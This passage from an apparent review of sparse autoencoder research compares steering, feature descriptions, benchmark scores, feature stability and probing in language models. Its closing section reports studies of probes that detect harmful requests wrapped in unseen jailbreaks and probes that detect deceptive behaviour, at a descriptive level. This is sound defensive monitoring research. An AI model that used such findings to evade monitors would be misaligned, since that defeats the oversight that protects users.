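The table gives scores for Gemma-2-9B with steering at two layers. The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues' own runs, and the others are Wu and colleagues' published results. Prompting means telling the model in words to include the concept. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights, while LoReFT and ReFT-r1 learn from examples how to edit the activations. Difference in means steers with the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that don't.

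| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as published with AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without selection | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain from selection as two- to threefold, but this compares their results with the published SAE scores. When they reran the SAEs without selection, the scores were already higher than the published ones, perhaps because they drew different instructions or because ratings by a language model are unstable. Compared with that rerun, selection raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The average with selection also covers only the concepts whose features passed the filter, so a team that needs to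 steer towards a particular concept may find that its feature was removed.

Jørgensen and Hansen started from the concepts and looked for features to match them. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites where users tag posts by topic. For each pair of tag and feature, they computed an F1 score, adjusted so that rare and common tags were comparable. They then dropped features with an output score below 0.001, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these steps, the SAEs scored almost as high as LoRA but still lower than prompting.

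When Jørgensen and Hansen left out the output score and matched features to tags only by when they fired, steering with the chosen features still produced the tagged concept surprisingly well. A high F1 score requires both specificity and sensitivity, so these two properties seem to be compatible with causal connection in the best-matched features. This doesn't show that all three occur together in ordinary features, most of which don't match any tag well.

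The feature that best matches a behaviour may also not be the best one for steering it. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several tasks and steering methods, choosing features only by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour gave suboptimal results. Features whose directions were close to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well. Feature splitting could explain this, because it divides a concept among several features, so the top-ranked one is only part of what the model uses.

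Prompting had the highest score in all these comparisons. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the comparison can seem unfair, since the model was trained to follow instructions. The unfairness doesn't matter to someone who only wants the model to mention baseball. But a prompt can't show what a particular feature does, so researchers who want to test a feature's description still need to steer.

### Descriptions based on what a feature promotes

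The usual pipeline generates a feature's description from the texts that activate it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares this pipeline with two methods based on the model's output. In both, a language model writes the description from a list of tokens. VocabProj lists the tokens that the logit lens ranks highest and lowest for the feature. TokenChange clamps the feature to a high value on 32 random excerpts and lists the tokens whose logits change most on average. Only TokenChange is an intervention, since VocabProj skips the layers between the feature and the output.

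They tested each description against the feature's inputs and outputs. For inputs, they used the test with ten newly written texts that He and colleagues later applied to SAEExplainer. For outputs, they generated three sets of text, one by steering with the feature and two by steering with random features. A judge read the description and tried to choose the matching set. Guessing would be correct a third of the time.

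For features from Gemma-2, Llama-3.1 and GPT-2 small, descriptions based on activating texts better predicted inputs, while those based on outputs better predicted the effects of steering. The differences were often large, reaching 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined all three methods generally did best on both tests, and in Gemma-2 they beat the best single method by 6 to 10 points on each.

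It helps to know both which texts activate a feature and which words it promotes. For example, one feature fired mainly on text about business and competition, and it promoted words about war. Together, these facts suggest that it helps the model produce expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Someone who read a description based only on the activating texts would not know that steering with this feature might make the model write about war.

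Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 SAE features. The descriptions were similar for 41 features. For 23, they covered different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output-based description was a more general version of the other. The remaining 13 had descriptions with no clear relation. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement is probably more common among features in general.

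The output-based methods can also describe features with no known activating texts. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma-2-2B that a public database listed as never firing, and built prompts from the tokens these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features in the residual stream, the main activations that pass from layer to layer, but only 9% of those in MLP layers, whose outputs are added to that stream. Many of these features fired on just a start-of-text marker and one other token. Counts of unused features can therefore be too high, although a feature that fires only on such unusual inputs may have little practical value.

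Both methods express a feature's effect as a list of tokens, so they are less suitable for features that are hard to put into words, such as one that tracks a position in the text.

### Side effects and the usable range

Steering can also have effects that the feature's description doesn't mention. In Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Esin Durmus and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics. They varied the steering factor from −20 to 20 and tested the model's general knowledge, medical knowledge, social bias and political opinions.

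Accuracy on general knowledge held up for feature values between −5 and 5 and fell sharply at more extreme values. To the researchers' surprise, this range was the same for all 29 features. Within it, some effects matched the features' descriptions. For example, raising the feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased anti-abortion answers by 50%.

But it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, whereas a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9%. Raising another feature, which fired on discussions of gender bias, increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. Its description was correct about the topic but gave no indication of whether steering would make the model more or less biased.

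Some of these side effects may come from descriptions that are too narrow. If the anti-abortion feature represents conservative politics, its effect on answers about immigration is not a side effect. Breadth can also be useful. A feature for considering multiple perspectives reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

The results are noisy because Durmus and colleagues estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model while it was reading the question, which may have changed how it understood the question. In a few preliminary tests, prompting had side effects comparable to those of steering. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) interpret the Anthropic results as showing that steering reduced bias but worsened performance, and they report similar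 observations of their own.

### Does strong steering leave the model's normal range?

Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that adding a large vector may produce internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. The output may then show how the model fails in such states rather than what the feature does. For example, someone who saw only the output from strong steering with the layer 8 feature for "primary" might conclude that the feature makes the model talk about schools, but it had no such effect at moderate strengths.

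Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing features at strengths that disturb the model equally. Gur-Arieh and colleagues adjusted each feature's steering strength until the model's next-token probabilities changed by a fixed amount, measured by KL divergence. A judge could then recognise the right feature only from the kind of change, not its size. It also helps to check whether an effect begins at low strengths and whether the model can still do unrelated tasks.

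By that standard, general damage is an unlikely explanation for the side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, because they appeared within the range where accuracy stayed normal. However, normal accuracy doesn't prove that the activations were normal, since a model may answer multiple-choice questions correctly from activations it would never produce by itself.

The objection is more serious when researchers use steering to explain the unsteered model than when a team only wants to control the output. A team that only wants control can accept unusual activations as long as the text is good on the prompts it cares about. Ablation is better suited to explanation because it removes only activation that the model itself produced. It can still create an unusual state if the other active features never occur without the one removed.

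Anthropic's researchers suggest an alternative they did not test, multiplicative steering, which would rescale features that are already active. It should stay closer to the model's usual activations, but it can't introduce a concept that is absent.

### Whether a feature has the same effect in every context

Using a feature to control a model's output assumes that the feature pushes the output in a similar way each time. Hoang and colleagues tested this in July 2026 by ablating the same feature in many texts and comparing the changes in the logits. They expected the consistency of the effect to depend on the feature's role. A feature for Paris might support the same words in any text about Paris, but a feature that helps with copying should support "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect would vary even if it worked perfectly.

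They call features of the first kind "value-like" and features for operations such as copying "pointer-like". They looked for both in three SAEs of Gemma-2-2B (ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka). Each had about 65,000 features and used the activations after layer 12, about halfway through the model.

Hoang and colleagues used four tasks to find pointer-like features, and in each one the prompt shows the model what to do. In the first, the model copies the word that followed an earlier pattern. In the second, it learns from the prompt which label belongs to which pair of trigger words, then finds a pair among distracting words and gives its label. In the third, it applies rules about invented categories. In the fourth, it translates words after a few examples, which is a mixed case because the model also needs to know the vocabulary.

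The researchers kept features that were active on at least 90% of the examples and across nearly all versions of the prompt. This gave 239 entries over the four tasks and three SAEs, with some features counted more than once. In the TopK SAE, for example, the copying and label tasks shared four out of ten features.

They then ablated all the selected features for each task together, adding the reconstruction error back. They used only examples that the model had answered correctly, so accuracy was 100% before the ablation. On the label task, ablating nine features of the TopK SAE lowered accuracy to 18.4%. As a control, they ablated each of 20 random sets of nine features that fired about as often and as strongly as the selected ones, and average accuracy was 93.6%.

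The selected features mattered more than the controls in all 12 combinations of task and SAE, though the drop ranged from 4.3 to 82.1 percentage points. Because these results apply to each set of features as a whole, they don't show that every feature in it was necessary.

For the second part of the study, Hoang and colleagues ablated features one at a time and scaled each change in the logits to length 1, giving a direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ for each text i. Their main measure of consistency is the average similarity between pairs of directions over n texts:

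$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i \ne k} \mathbf{v}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_k$$

C is 1 if ablation always changes the logits in the same direction, and near 0 if the directions are unrelated. It can also be low when the directions follow a simple pattern, such as one direction in half the texts and the opposite direction in the rest. Further tests therefore looked for opposite directions, several clusters of directions, or a few dimensions that together contain most of the variation.

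Only 3 of the 239 pointer-like entries had one consistent direction. Another three had effects that varied within a few dimensions, 74 had diffuse effects, and 159 didn't fit any of the patterns well enough to classify. None of the nine features in the label task had a consistent direction, although ablating them together made the model fail on most examples. A feature can therefore be active in nearly every instance of a task, and belong to a set the model needs for that task, without being usable as a fixed control.

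The value-like features came from the city and country questions in *RAVEL*. Hoang and colleagues used an automated search to select features that could together change a city's country, and kept those with a measurable effect in at least eight texts:

| SAE | Features tested | One direction | A few dimensions | Diffuse | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 7,715 | 5 | 1,078 | 1,860 | 4,760 |
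| TopK | 1,167 | 14 | 424 | 277 | 441 |
| Matryoshka | 1,750 | 6 | 530 | 452 | 759 |

A few other features had opposite or clustered directions. Value-like features were more orderly than pointer-like ones. In the ReLU SAE, 14% of value-like features had effects in a few dimensions, compared with 36% in the TopK SAE and 30% in the Matryoshka SAE. But a single consistent direction was again very rare.

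Many features were left unclassified, which limits what these counts can show, and Hoang and colleagues warn against applying their conclusions to those features. Excluding them raises the shares, but consistent directions remain uncommon, at 3 of 80 among pointer-like features and 5 of 2,955, 14 of 726 and 6 of 991 among value-like features. The boundaries between the patterns also depend on thresholds chosen by the researchers, who used at most 64 texts per feature.

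Some of the inconsistency may come from features with very small effects. The search selected 12,900 features for a city's country in the ReLU SAE alone, and the analysis included any effect larger than numerical zero. Once the effects are scaled to length 1, a tiny, irregular effect counts as much as a large one.

The measure is also stricter than many uses of steering require, because it covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose that ablating a feature always lowers the logit of "France" by 1, but also changes the other logits by a combined length of 3, in directions that are unrelated from one text to the next. The similarity between any two texts is then 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1, even though the effect on "France" is the same every time. The feature could still be used to lower that logit if the other changes don't matter, but not if the other logits have to stay the same.

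All the results come from layer 12 of one small model. Arad and colleagues found that features with a strong, predictable effect on the output mostly occur in the last third of a model, so layer 12 may be a poor place to look for consistent directions. A later layer leaves fewer steps in which the context can alter a feature's effect. Hoang and colleagues propose repeating the analysis layer by layer to see where effects spread out.

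## Surveys that score many features on several properties

Most of the experiments so far measured one property at a time, or compared two properties on features the researchers had picked. Surveys score large samples of features, or many whole SAEs, on several properties and calculate how the scores correlate.

Two properties trade off when improving one makes the other worse and nothing else changes. Suppose that raising the firing threshold takes feature A from 70% specificity and 80% sensitivity to 90% and 60%, and takes feature B from 40% and 50% to 60% and 30%. Both features have the trade-off, but A beats B on both properties at either threshold, so a survey of many such features would find a positive correlation. A correlation near zero means only that one score is little help in predicting the other, and doesn't settle whether the properties trade off.

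A survey can compare the features within one SAE or the average scores of different SAEs. The correlation between two properties can have opposite signs in these two comparisons, as it does for interpretability and sensitivity.

### Interpretability and sensitivity

Tian and colleagues measured both properties in a published SAE of Gemma-2-2B with about a million features. They ran it on 2 million tokens and collected 15 excerpts for each feature, ten from its strongest activations and five sampled in proportion to activation strength. Each excerpt contained the activating token and ten tokens on each side. They then gave GPT-4.1-mini the 15 excerpts and had it write ten new texts like them. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activated it.

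They measured interpretability with the automated score from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a collection of tests for comparing SAEs. The score comes from a detection test with 14 excerpts per feature. Four activate the feature, and the other ten are taken from random places in the text, where the feature is usually off. A judge that always answered "inactive" would therefore score about 10/14, or 0.71.

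Across 2,061 features, the correlation between interpretability and sensitivity scores was 0.24. More interpretable features were slightly more sensitive on average, so these scores show no sign of a trade-off. The true correlation in this sample is probably stronger, because random error in either score pulls a correlation towards zero. Ten texts give only a rough estimate of sensitivity, and the interpretability score has errors too. When Tian and colleagues inspected features that scored high on sensitivity and low on interpretability, most looked easy to interpret.

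An interpretability score of at least 0.9 allows one mistake in 14. Of the 1,347 features that reached it, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of these had 0.2 or less. Tian and colleagues conclude that many interpretable features have poor sensitivity, but the 82 are only about 6% of the group. Some of them may have scored low by chance. A feature that fires on 80% of suitable texts has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer out of ten. It would almost never fire on two or fewer, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23.

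Another possible explanation is that GPT-4.1-mini wrote bad texts. To check this, human annotators compared 102 texts with excerpts that activated a feature, without knowing where each text came from. They rated 79% of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the excerpts, compared with 83% of real activating texts. They rated every text written for another feature as unrelated or only weakly related.

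This is good evidence that the generated texts match what people see in the excerpts. But it doesn't rule out that a feature responds to something narrower that the annotators didn't notice, and the feature may be sensitive to that narrower concept. A smaller problem is that some texts opened with the words meant to activate the feature, so those words had no context before them. Tian and colleagues think this may explain three of the eight interpretable features with zero sensitivity.

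### Which features the sensitivity survey left out

Tian and colleagues selected the 2,061 features from a random sample of 10,000. They dropped features that had fewer than 15 activating excerpts or that fired on fewer than 90% of their own excerpts after the excerpts were shortened. A feature can fail the second test because it needs more than ten tokens of earlier context. The survey therefore favours common features that respond to something visible in a short text.

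This affects the main result about width. In published SAEs of Gemma-2-2B, average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 at a width of 65,000 to 0.85–0.87 at 1 million. But the shortening test excluded 51% of the features at the smaller width and 79% at the larger one. If the excluded features could have any sensitivity from 0 to 1, the average over all features could be anywhere from 0.46 to 0.97 at the smaller width and from 0.18 to 0.97 at the larger. On those bounds alone, average sensitivity might rise with width.

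Two checks make that unlikely. The decline remained when Tian and colleagues changed the 90% cut-off, and when they reweighted the features so that every SAE had the same mix of rare and common ones. They also published averages with and without the exclusions for a set of smaller SAEs of the same model. Averaged over seven SAE designs, these were:

| Width | Features excluded | Sensitivity, all features | Sensitivity after exclusion |
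|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 20% | 0.92 | 0.984 |
| 16,000 | 29% | 0.88 | 0.982 |
| 65,000 | 39% | 0.83 | 0.981 |

In these SAEs, nearly all of the decline was among the excluded features. They may really be less sensitive, or they may need more context than a short text provides. Either would lower the average for all features, and the figures don't distinguish between the two. The decline from 65,000 to 1 million features is better supported, because it appears even among features that respond to short texts, but it is only about 7 percentage points for a sixteenfold increase in width. At a fixed width, SAEs with a higher L0 had more sensitive features, as one would expect if sparsity pressure causes absorption.

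### Interpretability and steering

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs with 16,384 features each, using five designs at six levels of L0 on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B. Each SAE's interpretability and steering scores are averages over the same 100 of its features. The steering score is the AxBench score, which combines ratings for the concept, the instruction and fluency.

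They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's tau, which compares SAEs in pairs. A pair agrees if the SAE with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score, and disagrees if it has the lower one. Ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 if both scores rank the SAEs identically, −1 if one ranking reverses the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Over all 4,005 pairs it was 0.298, which means that about 65% of the pairs agreed. The result differed considerably with L0. In the table, p is the probability of a value at least that far from zero if the scores were unrelated:

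| L0 | Tau | p |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 0.85 |

The negative values at high L0 could easily be due to chance. They are consistent with the association disappearing as more features become active, but they don't show that clearer features steer worse.

Each row also mixes SAEs of three language models. If one model's features are both easier to describe and easier to steer with, tau will be positive even if the two properties are unrelated within each model. Tau was 0.22, 0.31 and 0.46 within the three models, so differences between models can't explain all of the correlation. But those comparisons mix different levels of L0, which could affect both scores. Wang and colleagues don't report a comparison that holds both the model and L0 fixed. Such a comparison would have only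 five SAEs in each group.

A more serious problem is that both scores depend on the same description of each feature, which a language model wrote from the feature's activating texts. One judge used the description to predict where the feature fires, and another used it to decide whether the steered text contained the concept. A poor description can lower both scores even if the feature is fine. One feature was described as "technical or numerical concepts in a variety of contexts", which is little help in predicting when it fires or recognising what it adds to a text.

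Shared errors of this kind would usually raise tau, so the true correlation between the features' interpretability and steering quality may be below 0.298. Vague descriptions can also lower it, since almost any text might seem to fit them. Random error in the scores lowers tau too. Average steering scores were only 0.13 to 0.17 out of 2, so a few successful features could change an SAE's rank. Scoring the steered text against separately written descriptions would remove the shared errors.

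Wang and colleagues then looked for features that steer the model well. On the prompt "From my experience,", they amplified one feature at a time and measured the change in the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Keeping only the features with the largest changes in either direction raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 in Gemma-2-9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 in Qwen-2.5-3B. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the researchers tried several ways of setting the cutoff and kept the best one for each SAE.

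They report that selection made the link between interpretability and steering vanish, based on a tau of −0.07 between each SAE's interpretability and its *gain*, the percentage by which selection raised its steering score. A tau near zero for gains can coexist with a positive link between interpretability and the final steering scores. Suppose a more interpretable SAE improves from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.30. The first steers better before and after selection, yet it gains 100% while the second gains 200%. The interpretability score also covers all 100 features, not just the selected ones, so this result doesn't show whether the best features for steering are hard to interpret.

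A correlation across SAEs can't answer that question either. An SAE with clear features on average may steer well on average even if its clearest features are not the ones that steer. The earlier weak negative correlation between a feature's causal role and its description's score was across individual features, so it doesn't contradict the positive tau.

### One benchmark with eight measures

SAEBench measures more properties at once. Karvonen, Rager and their co-workers trained over 200 SAEs with seven designs, at widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 and a wide range of L0, and scored them on eight measures:

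| Measure | Procedure | What a good score indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | Run the model on the SAE's reconstruction | The reconstruction preserves the model's predictions |
| Automated interpretability | Predict activations from a description | Features are easy to describe |
| Sparse probing | Classify texts by a labelled concept, usually with one feature | One feature tracks the concept |
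| Absorption | Find words on which a first-letter feature fails and another takes over | General features miss few instances |
| Spurious correlation removal | Ablate a few features to remove an unwanted concept from a classifier | Those features contain the whole concept |
| Targeted probe perturbation | Ablate one class's features and test classifiers for every class | Classes have separate features |
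| RAVEL | Change one fact about a city and keep the others | Interventions are selective |
| Unlearning | Suppress features for dangerous biology | The model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest |

To measure spurious correlation removal, the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors are men and all the nurses are women. It learns to use gender as well as profession. They then ablate the features most related to gender and test the classifier on a balanced set, which includes female professors and male nurses. The score is

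$$S = \frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{ideal}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

where each A is an accuracy on the balanced set, and "ideal" refers to a classifier trained directly on profession. If the accuracies are 60% before ablation, 75% after it and 90% for the ideal classifier, S is 0.5. Neither this measure nor targeted probe perturbation runs the rest of the language model. Both test whether concepts are separate in the SAE, so a good score isn't evidence that the features affect what the model writes.

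No design scored best on every measure. At an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs were best or close to best on absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL and the two ablation measures, but TopK and BatchTopK SAEs preserved the model's predictions better. Plain ReLU SAEs scored worse than the other designs on five measures, but with 65,000 features and an L0 above 200, they had the best sparse probing scores of all. Karvonen and colleagues decided against a combined score because its weights would be arbitrary and it would hide these differences. The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs on spurious correlation removal didn't appear in Pythia-160M, a much smaller model that may represent such concepts poorly.

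Changing L0 within a design comes closer to testing for a trade-off than a correlation does, because most other choices stay the same. A lower L0 often improved interpretability, while a higher L0 reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and the scores on RAVEL and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. This conflict is between averages for whole dictionaries. RAVEL uses a trained selection of many features for each edit, so a better score at high L0 doesn't mean that individual features give better control.

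As SAE width increased from 4,000 to 65,000 features, interpretability scores generally rose in every design, but Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity fell in the same collection of SAEs. The two properties therefore seem to conflict when SAEs of different widths are compared. Within the SAE with a million features, however, the more interpretable features also tended to be more sensitive. Both results can be true if a wider SAE adds many narrow, easily described features that activate in place of the general ones on some instances.

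Matryoshka SAEs have little absorption, but they too became less sensitive as they grew. They also lost the most features to the shortening test, with 50% lost at a width of 65,000 on Gemma-2-2B. Their general features may depend on longer passages, in which case short texts would be a poor test of them.

A good score can also have an uninteresting cause. In an early web version of *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) found less absorption in ReLU SAEs than in other designs. After they improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption. They think the first result came from a large share of features that never fired, since such features can't absorb anything.

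### Scores that partly random SAEs can match

If a score shows that training has found meaningful features, an SAE with random parts should do much worse on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this with three restricted SAEs. The first kept its decoder directions fixed at their random starting values and trained the rest. The second kept its encoder weights fixed instead. In the third, called "soft-frozen", each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

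The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. With the BatchTopK design, their average interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs and 0.5 for guessing. On RAVEL they matched or beat the fully trained SAEs. Their reconstruction was a little worse: with the JumpReLU design, they explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for fully trained SAEs.

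But a soft-frozen direction isn't random. It can keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a concept at right angles to that point. Two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room to learn. These results show that directions can score highly without moving far from where they started.

The fully frozen versions are a stricter test, and they did worse on most measures. With a frozen decoder or encoder, the JumpReLU SAE explained about 60% of the variance. On RAVEL, BatchTopK SAEs with a frozen decoder scored 0.57 to 0.62, while fully trained ones scored 0.72 to 0.74. An intervention that does nothing scores 0.5, so the frozen-decoder SAEs improved on that baseline by at most about half as much as the fully trained ones. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability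 score above 0.7.

Sparse probing was the exception. At an L0 of 225, the best single feature classified concepts with 70% accuracy whether the decoder was frozen or trained, and accuracy was still 65% with a frozen encoder. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance. The frozen-decoder SAE also had a trained encoder, so it could still learn when each feature should fire.

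A high interpretability score shows that a language model can predict when the feature fires, and a high sparse probing score shows that a dictionary contains at least one useful classifier for the concept. Both can be valuable, but neither shows that the model being studied uses the feature's direction or that training recovered that model's own concepts. Soft-frozen and fully trained SAEs differ by 0.02 in interpretability, so an equally small difference between two designs is weak evidence that one is better.

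Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a rejection of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues used a different control, training SAEs on a language model with random weights instead of randomising part of the SAE. SAEs for the trained language model scored significantly higher on most measures, though not on targeted probe perturbation. This supports some of the measures by showing that their scores depend on structure in the language model, even where they change little when the SAE is restricted.

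Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known concepts in 100 dimensions. About 20 concepts were present at a time, and some were far more common than others. Four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the concepts, almost all of them among the most frequent, while the TopK SAE recovered 43%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the concepts behind them. The exact percentages may not carry over to language models, because concepts overlap much more in 100 dimensions than they would in the thousands of dimensions of a real model.

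### Whether features recur between training runs

Researchers who describe a feature and test its effects may also want to know whether another training run would find it. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with reference SAEs trained on 500 million.

They paired each feature with one in the reference SAE, first by encoder weights and then separately by decoder direction. A feature has a consistent counterpart if both pairings give the same partner. For a strict match, both cosine similarities must also exceed 0.7. The results for Gemma-2-2B were:

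| Design | Training tokens | Consistent counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The benchmark scores hardly tracked this increase. Reconstruction was close to the reference even with 5 million tokens, and interpretability scores rose with more data in some SAEs and fell in others. Two SAEs can therefore have similar scores while most of their features fail the strict test. Paired features that fail it can also respond to different concepts. In one pair with moderate similarity, the feature from the SAE trained on less data responded to medical topics, while its counterpart responded to mathematical expressions, code and lists.

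These figures measure how features change with the amount of training data, not how much they vary between equally long runs. They may also overstate agreement between independent runs. In two of three published examples, the matching features had the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests both SAEs started from the same random weights.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in random seed. They counted how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7 between decoder directions. On average, a feature had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs. Most features recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few were in between. The average is higher than the rate Ghosh and colleagues found, but the two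 figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different models, amounts of data and matching rules.

The stable features, which recurred in at least 95% of runs, had higher interpretability scores than the unstable ones, which recurred in at most 5%, and 4.5 times as many stable features had a perfect score. Removing stable features also damaged the model's predictions more, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their weaker and less frequent activity. The stable features were therefore both more interpretable and more causally important, which is hard to reconcile with a general conflict between the two properties. However, because this comparison is between groups, it doesn't show that the most interpretable stable features are the most important ones.

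The unstable features were often narrow. Their descriptions mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. These word-fragment features scored lower on interpretability, which suggests that interpretability scores don't simply favour narrow features.

An unstable feature isn't necessarily noise. Suppose a model's activity varies within a plane. One training run may describe the plane with one pair of directions, and another run with a different pair. No feature recurs, but both pairs cover the same activity. Gerasimov and colleagues found this pattern in their SAEs, where the unstable features of different runs covered similar regions of the activation space.

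They also built new SAEs by pooling features from several runs, removing near-duplicates and keeping those most likely to recur. After brief further training, these SAEs reconstructed the activations almost as well as ordinary ones and scored about the same on SAEBench. The extra training made some features less likely to recur, which suggests that unstable directions can still help with reconstruction.

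## Reports from practical use

A team can't judge from good benchmark scores whether features would help with its work. Several groups have used features for tasks that don't require an SAE, such as recognising harmful requests or making a model forget dangerous facts, and compared the results with those of simpler methods. The simpler methods usually worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted. Features were more useful for suggesting concepts that nobody had thought to look for.

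### Detecting a known concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared probes on SAE features with ordinary probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. They trained the classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. Their SAE probe was a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average activation differed most between the two classes. Five baseline methods, including ordinary logistic regression, used the raw activations. They scored each classifier by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

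For each task, the researchers picked the method with the best AUC on validation data and recorded its AUC on separate test data. They did this once with only the baselines and once with SAE probes added. With balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. They had expected features to help most when the data were poor, because a classifier restricted to a few meaningful features is less able to fit noise. But SAE probes brought no meaningful gain when the researchers cut the training set to as few as two examples, made one class rare or flipped up to half of the labels.

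SAE probes also tended to do worse than logistic regression on unfamiliar data. In one task, recognising the phrase "living room", a feature described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones. Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, and found that the feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation and didn't fire on the French one at all. Its scope was therefore narrower than its description suggested. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, responded in several languages.

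The probes might also have relied on features unrelated to the task. To test this, the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model rank each probe's eight features by how relevant their descriptions were to the task. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUC on unfamiliar data by 0.024 for "living room" and by 0.052 for another task. These gains are small compared with the drop from 0.99 to 0.64, so irrelevant features were not the main problem.

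Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, not just at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, the result depended heavily on the baseline:

| SAE probe uses | Baseline uses | Datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|---|
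| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| All tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of the two | Better of the two | 8.7% |

The baseline that used all tokens was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. More than half of the apparent advantage came from comparing a method that could use the whole text with one that couldn't.

### Harmful requests and new jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how well features could recognise that a user wants help with something harmful, a task closer to real monitoring. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different datasets. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get a model to comply. Other prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for something innocuous, such as the request's word count. The test set used jailbreaks and innocuous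 instructions absent from training.

An ordinary linear probe was close to perfect even on unfamiliar data. The best single SAE feature did worse, although it came close in some cases after Smith and colleagues trained the SAE further on chat conversations. Probes with five or more SAE features were nearly perfect on familiar data but lost more accuracy than the linear probe on unfamiliar data. Smith and colleagues had expected them to lose less, because they thought a probe with few features would pick up fewer accidental patterns. They also mention work by Apollo Research in which linear probes beat SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

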